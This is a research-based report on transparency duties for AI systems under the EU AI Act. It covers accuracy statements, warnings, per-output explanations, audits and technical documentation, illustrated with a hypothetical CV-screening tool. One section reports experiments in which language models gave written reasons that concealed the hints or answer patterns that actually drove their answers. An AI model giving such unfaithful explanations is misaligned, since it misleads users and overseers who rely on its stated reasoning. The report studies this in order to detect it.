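Recruiters who use the CV tool rarely receive such feedback, because they learn how their hires turn out only months later and never find out about the people they rejected, so the accuracy figure in the tool's instructions may influence them for years. Because the model's predictions were identical in every group, a false figure would have changed behaviour as much as a true one. An accuracy statement that nobody checks could therefore do more harm than no statement at all.

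The effect does not always occur. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines combined with an accuracy statement did not significantly raise people's trust in a model.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether people give better answers when they know how accurate an AI adviser is. They gave 545 people transcripts of an old American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them lie. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw the AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The adviser was right in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases, and the researchers told half of the participants this figure.

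| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, figure hidden | Switched, figure disclosed | Change in correct answers, hidden | Change in correct answers, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When the figure was hidden, participants in all three groups expected the adviser to be right about 60% of the time. Disclosure therefore corrected their expectations of the two weaker advisers but gave them no new information about the best one. It prevented a significant loss with the weakest adviser. Even then, people followed that adviser in 14% of cases, although they knew it did worse than random guessing, which is right a third of the time.

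Across all groups, 37% of participants' final answers were correct without disclosure and 38% with it, a difference that was not significant. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit, because the people who learned about the weakest adviser happened to start with fewer correct answers. Still, the gain was small even though everyone received the figure, in one sentence, just before deciding.

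If recruiters behave similarly, accuracy statements mainly help them when a tool is less accurate than they expect. Providers of such tools have the most to lose from publishing accuracy figures, so a voluntary scheme would probably miss the cases where disclosure helps most.

### Telling users where a system fails

A more specific statement might work better than an overall figure. Cabrera and colleagues tested "behaviour descriptions", which state how well a system does on a certain kind of case rather than explain why it produced a single output. They recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from an AI system described as "90% accurate", and some saw those answers with a warning beside cases from the system's two weak areas, for example that the model was 20% accurate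 for this type of instance. The answers were actually simulated, and 73% of them were correct.

- **Hotel reviews.** People with the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone, by an estimated 6 to 22 percentage points. They would have done better still by always accepting the AI's answer.
- **Birds.** People with the AI and the warnings again beat those working alone, and on average also beat the AI. The warnings clearly helped with two similar woodpeckers, which people could tell apart once they knew not to trust the AI.
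- **Satellite images.** The three groups did about equally well. People were already right about 90% of the time without help.

The warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with the AI alone, although with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who knew that the AI was unreliable on short reviews still could not tell which ones were fake, so they could not act on the warning. In the woodpecker task, people had the skill to correct the AI's error.

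A recruiter can probably correct the tool's error on career changers by reading the CV. But if the instructions say only that the tool is less accurate for applicants under 25, she may not know what to do differently. Providers could make the instructions more useful by naming the cases a person can check and putting the rest in the technical documentation.

The warnings in this experiment also appeared beside the case in question, and Yin and colleagues repeated their accuracy figure with every prediction, so people saw the information when they needed it. Users may not see a paragraph in a manual at that point, so instructions for use alone are likely to have a smaller effect. However, a warning on the recruiter's screen could be one of the technical aids that the instructions must describe.

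### Warnings and medical decisions

Medical research gives some idea of how warnings work when the cases users are looking for are rare. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments on software that marks possible cancers in images. Strong warnings about the software's drawbacks reduced false alarms whether cancers were common or rare in the test images. They reduced missed cancers only when cancers were common, but in real screening cancers are rare. Overreliance on the software declined but never disappeared.

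Good applicants are also rare in the hiring example, at one in ten. If the comparison holds, a warning would make recruiters more critical of applicants with the label but would not help them find the 20 good applicants without it. The tool's mistakes harm those 20 applicants, who never see the instructions.

Even training in AI literacy may not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which the bias persisted after training when people used a language model for diagnosis. The training may have reduced the bias, but if some remains after a course, a few pages of instructions are unlikely to remove it.

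People can also benefit from an AI system without knowing anything about it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections more accurately with the help of a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time, although they had received no information about it. The most experienced physicians reached the highest accuracy. The students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow the system when it was wrong. An employer that gives the CV tool to its newest recruiters would therefore be giving it to the people who most need good instructions and are least able to act on them.

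## Whether explanations shown with each output help

The instructions for use describe the CV tool in general, so a recruiter can't learn from them why one applicant scored 72. She might learn this from an explanation beside the score, but it is unclear whether the AI Act requires one. The list in Article 13 does not, but some read the article's first paragraph as a duty to explain individual results. Article 86 gives that reading some support, because it entitles people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system to ask the deployer for the main elements of that decision. An employer can hardly supply these if the tool produces only a number.

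The official estimates leave out the cost of an explanation function, and experiments provide only limited evidence that one would improve hiring decisions. People usually decide about as accurately with an explanation as with the output alone, and in some experiments they also followed wrong outputs more often when given an explanation. Explanations help most when they make checking an answer easier than working it out.

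### What an explanation can look like

The recruiter might see any of the following next to the score of 72:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Sales experience +14, relevant degree +6, gap in employment −9" |
| Highlights | The sentences of the CV that raised the score most, in colour (on an X-ray, coloured regions of the image) |
| Similar cases | Three past applicants with similar CVs, and how they did in the job |
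| Counterfactual | "With a forklift licence, this applicant would score 81" |
| Confidence score | "65% certain that this applicant would do the job well" |
| Written reasons | A short paragraph, nowadays often from a language model |

A confidence score gives no reason for the output, so it is not strictly an explanation. Researchers include it as an alternative that most AI models can produce with little effort. All six kinds each concern a single output. A provider can also explain the tool's overall logic once, for instance in the instructions for use.

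### How researchers measure the benefit

The most direct measure is the accuracy of the person and the system together. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview an applicant, it is:

*joint accuracy = system's accuracy × share of correct outputs followed + (1 − system's accuracy) × share of wrong outputs overridden*

Suppose that the CV tool labels 100 applicants as suitable or unsuitable and gets 80 of them right. The other figures are also invented:

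| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels the recruiter follows | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong labels the recruiter follows | 50% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

With explanations, she overrides 8 correct labels instead of 12, but follows 14 wrong ones instead of 10. Joint accuracy stays the same, but she now trusts the tool more and repeats more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore measure reliance separately from accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, which is the second row of the table. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct output.

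Many studies also ask people how well they understood the system or how much they trusted it. These ratings are easy to collect but a poor substitute for the other measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. They reviewed 22 experiments on explanations and other aids. Seven found that the aids improved appropriate reliance, five found that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results are a weak guide to how experienced recruiters would behave.

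### Early experiments with laypeople

By 2020, several studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system's output comes with an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people using the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI would therefore have improved their results, whether or not they understood the AI.

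Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right. The results for the beer reviews were typical:

| Who decided | Correct answers |
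|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but showing highlights along with the AI's confidence score did not improve results further. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where most of the AI's errors were easy for people to spot and highlights improved their results on those errors by 5%.

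For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short reasons in plain language, based on a preparation book, but even these did not significantly raise accuracy. Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a human expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. A provider that asked its customers whether they valued the explanations would hear that they did, but would learn little about whether the explanations improved their decisions.

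The AI's original confidence scores did not match how often it was right, so the researchers first had to correct them. If the CV tool gives each of 100 applicants a 65% chance of being suitable, about 65 of them should turn out to be suitable, and the company would have to test this.

Instead of explaining each output, a provider can use a model so simple that people can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features of the apartment or all eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

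People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict, and in that sense they understood it. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model with its workings hidden, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

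For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. Two of their later experiments support this. People who could see the formula corrected the error better when they first made their own estimate without the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual layout.

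Both remedies would suit the CV tool. The employer could have recruiters form an opinion before they see the score, although this would use up much of the time the tool saves. The provider could also have the tool flag unusual CVs, such as one that lists the same job twice, which would take recruiters almost no time.

### Clinicians and a biased system

Explanations might be more useful to experts, who can recognise a bad reason. The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

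*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help, with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model most.

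| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

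The heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment can't rule out that heatmaps prevent more than half of the loss. Heatmaps are also only one kind of explanation. They show where a model found something but not what it found, so a clinician has to infer from a yellow patch on a bone that the model is estimating age. A sentence such as "this score depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better.

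A general warning may be a simpler remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in three experiments with invented tissue samples and a biased AI, warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

The CV tool could have a similar fault. If it gave lower scores to older applicants, the highlights might mark the year an applicant left school. A recruiter who thinks this means education affected the score would miss the problem. The company could find the bias much more reliably by comparing the average scores of older and younger applicants with the same qualifications.

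### Why checking has to be easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In a test of reading comprehension, for instance, someone who wants to check the AI's written reason has to read the passage anyway. In that situation, many people accept the AI's answer unread. The researchers see this as a choice people make by weighing effort against benefit, and not as an inevitable weakness of human thinking. In simplified form, people check an output if:

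*effort of checking < chance that the output is wrong × value of catching the error*

Researchers tested whether explanations help by asking 731 people to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also explained its suggestion by drawing a coloured line from the start to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the line ran through a wall.

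- **Difficulty of the task.** In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are laborious to solve, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** When the researchers wrote the same path out as directions ("left, up, right"), people relied too much on the AI about as often as with no explanation.
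- **Visibility of the error.** When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

This experiment gives the best available account of when explanations work, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The line showed how the AI had reached its answer and also let people check that answer, because an exit is wrong if the path to it crosses a wall. Feature weights for a CV don't allow this check. From "Sales experience +14", a recruiter can see what the tool counted, but not whether the applicant would sell well, which nobody can check on the day of the interview.

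She can check the facts behind the score, however. Suppose the tool displays "no forklift licence found" with a link to the section of the CV that lists qualifications. If following the link takes 20 seconds and reading the whole CV takes three minutes, she can check 300 applicants in 1 hour and 40 minutes instead of 15 hours. That would help her catch errors in how the tool reads CVs, but not errors in how it predicts performance, such as underrating people who have changed careers.

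### Meta-analyses and newer trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare results from different tasks, researchers often use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The relative skill of the two mattered far more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people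 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For the CV company, this means that hiring decisions may depend less on the explanation than on the skill of the recruiter who reads it.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same studies and found a possible reason for the disappointing average. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but plausible values range from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. People may need feedback to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers.

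None of the studies compared here varied the feedback itself, so another difference between them could explain the gap. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and explanations still did not help. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, hiring is an unfavourable setting for explanations, because recruiters rarely learn whether a score was correct.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolates the effect of an explanation more directly than either of those analyses, by comparing people who saw only an AI's output with people who also saw an explanation. Across 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in this comparison, the gain from explanations was small. It did not depend significantly on whether the explanation gave feature weights, similar cases or counterfactuals. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported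 larger gains.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that increased agreement with the AI would therefore have improved accuracy, so the result may exaggerate the benefit of explanations.

The best newer trials with specialists agree with Haag's result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant.

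In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten British clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. For each image, the explanation compared parts of the scan with similar parts of scans from the training data. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but with only ten participants the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates, but did not trust the model more.

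Individual clinicians differed widely, which the average doesn't show. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. A provider therefore can't assume that an explanation suits all the recruiters who will use it.

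Some recent results are more favourable. *Engaging with AI*, a 2025 experiment on high-stakes decisions, found that confidence levels and written explanations significantly improved accuracy. In the same experiment, people may have done worse when the AI asked them questions to make them think harder, probably because this took more effort. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could hand each prediction task to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability better, and so delegated more often and more effectively. A provider could put such an explanation in the instructions for use without building anything into the software.

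Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provide the largest collection of evidence on generative AI, including language models. They used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments, and the agents had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation.

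That result gives some support for showing written reasons, but the researchers call it exploratory. They compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used easier tasks or better models. They also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. A gain over people working alone can also come from people following a better system more closely, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

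### Whether the explanation is true

In the maze experiment, the researchers made sure each line matched the AI's suggestion, but real explanations can be wrong about the system they describe. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what actually caused the output, and *plausible* if it looks right to an expert. A provider can test the two separately. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, describes how researchers test faithfulness. They delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. To test plausibility, they compare those parts with the ones an expert would mark.

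To check the CV tool's explanation, the company could delete the highlighted sentence about sales experience and run the tool again. If the score stays at 72, that sentence was not the reason for it. Some methods would fail this test badly. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heatmap methods give results that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

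This risk is greater with written reasons from language models, because the models are very good at producing plausible text. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasons that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models by adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

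Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages may be out of date. Whatever the current percentages are, a recruiter who reads a single fluent explanation can't tell whether it is faithful. The CV company can check by changing one detail at a time. If an applicant's score falls when the company replaces the name of her university, but the written reason is still only "limited leadership experience", that reason is unfaithful.

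### What a legal duty could ask for

If every output had to come with an explanation, compliance would be easy to check. But a provider could comply by adding coloured highlights that customers like and that lead them to accept more wrong scores. The requirement would add software costs and might make decisions worse.

A rule about the result would require the provider to show that people using its explanations override more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones. Suppose that recruiters follow 60% of the CV tool's wrong labels without an explanation, and that the company wants to know whether an explanation reduces this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, it needs:

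*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 decisions on wrong labels in each group*

If the tool is wrong about 20% of applicants, a recruiter who judges 100 applications sees about 20 wrong labels. The company would need about 20 recruiters in each group. At two minutes per application and €32 an hour, their time would cost around €4,300, roughly half of the €8,000 a year that Renda and colleagues estimated for the paperwork. The test would actually need more recruiters, and so cost more, because decisions by the same recruiter resemble each other and people differ widely, as the sonographers did. The company would also have to repeat the test after a major redesign. For a provider with one product, the expense would be substantial but not impossible, and the test would provide direct evidence on whether the purpose of Article 13 is met.

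The article's first paragraph already allows this approach. The approach would also let a provider choose cheaper aids, such as a tested confidence score or links to the facts in the CV, where they work just as well.

Rejected applicants may also use explanations. An applicant who asks for the main elements of the decision needs to know what counted against her, whether or not the explanation makes recruiters more accurate. For her, faithfulness matters more than ease of checking. If the employer passes on a written explanation that she lacked sales experience, when the tool actually marked her down for two years of parental leave, she may take a sales course she doesn't need and never learn that she could have complained of discrimination.

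## What regulators and developers gain from the files

Suppose the applicant whom the CV tool marked down for two years of parental leave does complain. The AI Act allows anyone who suspects a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority can then use the provider's technical documentation and the logs, even if no recruiter read the instructions for use. Developers may also benefit if they notice a fault while writing the file and correct it before the tool goes on sale.

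### From a complaint to a finding

An investigation could go as follows:

1. **Reconstruct the decision.** The authority asks the employer for the log entries about the applicant. If the provider chose sensible events to log, the authority learns which version of the model scored her, when, and what the recruiter then decided.
2. **Find out how that version worked.** In the technical documentation, the authority looks up what the ranking optimises for, how much a gap in employment counts and where the training CVs came from. If the model learned from recruiters who disliked gaps, it probably does the same.
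3. **Compare the company's tests with real use.** The file must contain dated and signed test reports, so the authority can check them against the scores in the logs.
4. **Test the tool.** The authority submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap.
5. **Decide who is responsible.** If the instructions warned that scores are unreliable for people returning from leave, an employer who rejected low scorers unread ignored the warning. If the company found the problem in its tests and left it out of the instructions, the company is at fault.

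For the third step, suppose that the company's test report gives shortlisting rates of 30% for applicants without a gap and 28% for those who took parental leave. Over six months of real use, the authority counts:

| | Applications | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 9,000 | 2,700 | 30% |
| Parental leave | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

In the company's test, applicants who had taken leave did 93% as well as the others (28 ÷ 30). In real use, they did 40% as well (12 ÷ 30). The authority now knows to investigate this drop, though the drop does not prove discrimination, since the two groups may have applied for different jobs.

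The comparison is possible only if the data still exist. Providers and employers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If an applicant complains after eight months, the employer may therefore have already deleted the record of her score. The authority also needs the CVs, because it cannot tell from a log of scores who took parental leave.

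Without logs or documentation, the authority could still test the current version with pairs of CVs, which may well be the quickest way to detect bias. But it could not find out how an earlier version treated the applicant, or whether the company knew about the problem. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that nobody can work out a company's development process from the finished system, and that staff struggle to reconstruct it later.

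For AI in certain medical devices, a notified body examines the documentation before the product is sold and can refuse a certificate, so it can stop a faulty product before it harms anyone. However, the manufacturer pays the notified body. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) saw a conflict of interest when companies pay for certification, and described how a company could talk to the auditor before any official report existed.

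### What a court can establish

Under EU equality law, a claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. Rejected applicants rarely have such facts. Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company rejected twice, asked for information about the person it hired. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012 that she had no right to it, although a national court may count it against an employer if the employer refuses to give any information. The AI Act does not give applicants access to the technical documentation either, but an equality body that obtains it might find the missing facts there.

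A British case shows how missing information can prevent an assessment of bias. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. An expert witness could not tell whether the software discriminated because he had no access to the training data, which the manufacturer treated as commercially confidential. The court held that the police had breached their equality duty by never checking the software for bias, but whether it was biased remained unknown.

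Courts can also examine secrets without passing them on. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the court or authority, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A company with good documentation can submit this information quickly, and may use the same documents to defend itself against an unfounded claim.

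### What British auditors found in recruitment tools

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has already audited products like the CV tool and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Between August 2023 and May 2024, it examined developers and providers that had agreed to take part, and issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the National Law Review.

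BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, or let recruiters filter by protected characteristics. Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI* adds that accuracy and bias testing was inadequate, and that recruiters and providers had not clearly divided their legal responsibilities. The ICO (2024) reports that the companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

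The audits are good evidence that inspectors can find serious faults in hiring software. They are weaker evidence that a long technical file is useful, because the ICO was enforcing data protection law and an auditor can see a filter for protected characteristics on the screen. A description of the data processing would help more with inferences from names, which are harder to see. Much of the advice was about procedures. The largest group of recommendations concerned how the companies managed privacy, closely followed by impact assessments and risk management. Companies may also not have carried out the recommendations they accepted.

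### Few inspectors and untested claims

These audits required staff whom many EU countries had yet to appoint. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In August 2026, Denmark still had no designated national supervisor and no complaint route, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. The team of 36 described by Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* evaluates the most advanced AI models for the Commission and will not inspect the CV tool. Member states have until December 2027 to hire people for that work.

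Because the CV company assesses itself, the threat of an inspection matters a great deal. If the company thought only about fines, it would write the documents when:

*yearly chance of an inspection × fine > yearly cost of the paperwork*

Its maximum fine is €60,000 and the paperwork costs about €8,000 a year, so the yearly chance of a fine would have to exceed 13% (8,000 ÷ 60,000) for the paperwork to cost less than the expected fine. Renda and colleagues assumed one inspection every two years. At that rate, the expected fine would be up to €30,000 a year, but with so few supervisors in place, such frequent inspections seem unlikely.

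The formula leaves out some reasons to comply. An authority can order a tool off the market, which would cost the company much more than €60,000. Some people also take the threat of fines very seriously. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU who work with data for AI or on compliance. Most cited outside pressure, such as audits and fines, as their motive. One said that a big data protection fine would probably bankrupt the company, "so we are extra careful".

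Inspectors may also miss false claims. An official with a checklist can confirm that a file lists an accuracy of 80% without knowing whether the figure is true. To find out, the authority needs the test data and specialists who can repeat the test. The Act lets authorities demand the data, but they still have to employ the specialists.

Documents about procedures are particularly hard to judge, because a company can write an excellent procedure for testing bias and then test badly. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that the international certificate for AI management held by the start-up they studied confirms that an organisation has processes for governing AI, whereas the AI Act also sets requirements for each system. An authority therefore learns more from the test reports in the technical documentation than from the description of a quality management system.

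### How complete and accurate the documents are

Until authorities start requesting files under the Act, studies of medical devices provide a comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for devices it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of AI devices had no information on study participants' demographics, and 91.3% had no bias assessment.

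More recent figures are somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024:

- 15.5% of the summaries, or about 26, reported race or ethnicity.
- Fewer than a fifth of the devices had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate, so outsiders often could not work out how far to trust a positive result.
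- 16.7%, or about 28, reported a plan for later changes to the AI, similar to the planned changes that the AI Act asks providers to describe.

The summaries may omit information that manufacturers submitted to the FDA, so the percentages measure only what hospitals and researchers can check. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* recommends making demographic information and performance for each group compulsory in the package inserts of such products in Japan. Annex IV of the AI Act already requires providers to document accuracy for specific groups, so an EU inspector would at least notice if those figures were missing.

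Many systems never appear in government registers, which is a more basic problem. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that Dutch central government organisations had listed only 5% of their 433 AI systems in the public algorithm register. In the UK, a parliamentary committee counted just 33 published records in January 2025, although the government had told its departments to publish them. The EU database for high-risk systems could have the same gap if providers fail to register.

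The people Wang and Groth interviewed could offer some evidence for a hypothetical upcoming audit, such as accuracy checks or examples of bias tests, but many admitted they would struggle to produce everything the law requires. One engineer could show only what the team had tested the month before. Another participant joked that tracing a dataset from its source to the final model would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. Participants also found that notes in different places contradicted each other.

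Thirteen of the 14 people worked for organisations with at least 500 employees. The CV company has far fewer teams to ask, so keeping consistent records should be easier. But if it uses an outside language model, it never had some of the information.

A complete file can still contain errors. Winecoff and Bogen cite studies in which developers copied text from the documentation of a different system, or misunderstood bias and wrote that it was not relevant to their work. Some public documentation listed the wrong licence, which could lead other developers to break the licence terms.

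### What AI companies publish voluntarily

The benefit of a compulsory file depends on what companies would disclose anyway. The best-known measure covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. For Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average was 41 points:

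| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much any overlap improved the results.

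The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators for 2025, so part of the fall may come from different questions. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not, although its overall score was among the highest.

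The rise in 2024 came when the researchers asked companies to submit reports covering every indicator. The companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Many apparently already had the information and released it when asked for it item by item. This supports a prescriptive list, although companies could still decline to answer.

The index is only a rough guide to the CV company because it covers general-purpose models and measures public disclosure, whereas most of a high-risk provider's file is confidential. Companies that sell mainly to businesses also scored considerably higher than the others, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. The CV company sells to employers, so it might disclose more than the average foundation model developer even without a law.

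### Whether documentation changes what developers build

When a developer at the CV company has to justify in writing why the tool measures success as agreement with recruiters' past choices, she may realise that it will repeat their prejudice against parental leave, and choose another metric. Fixing the fault is usually easier before employers start using the tool.

Winecoff and Bogen looked for evidence of such effects in 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. They describe four ways in which documentation could help:

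- It tells other developers what a dataset or model is suitable for.
- It gives engineers, lawyers and managers a common basis for discussion.
- It prompts people to think about possible harm.
- It improves development in general, for instance by making people justify their choices or by preserving knowledge when staff leave.

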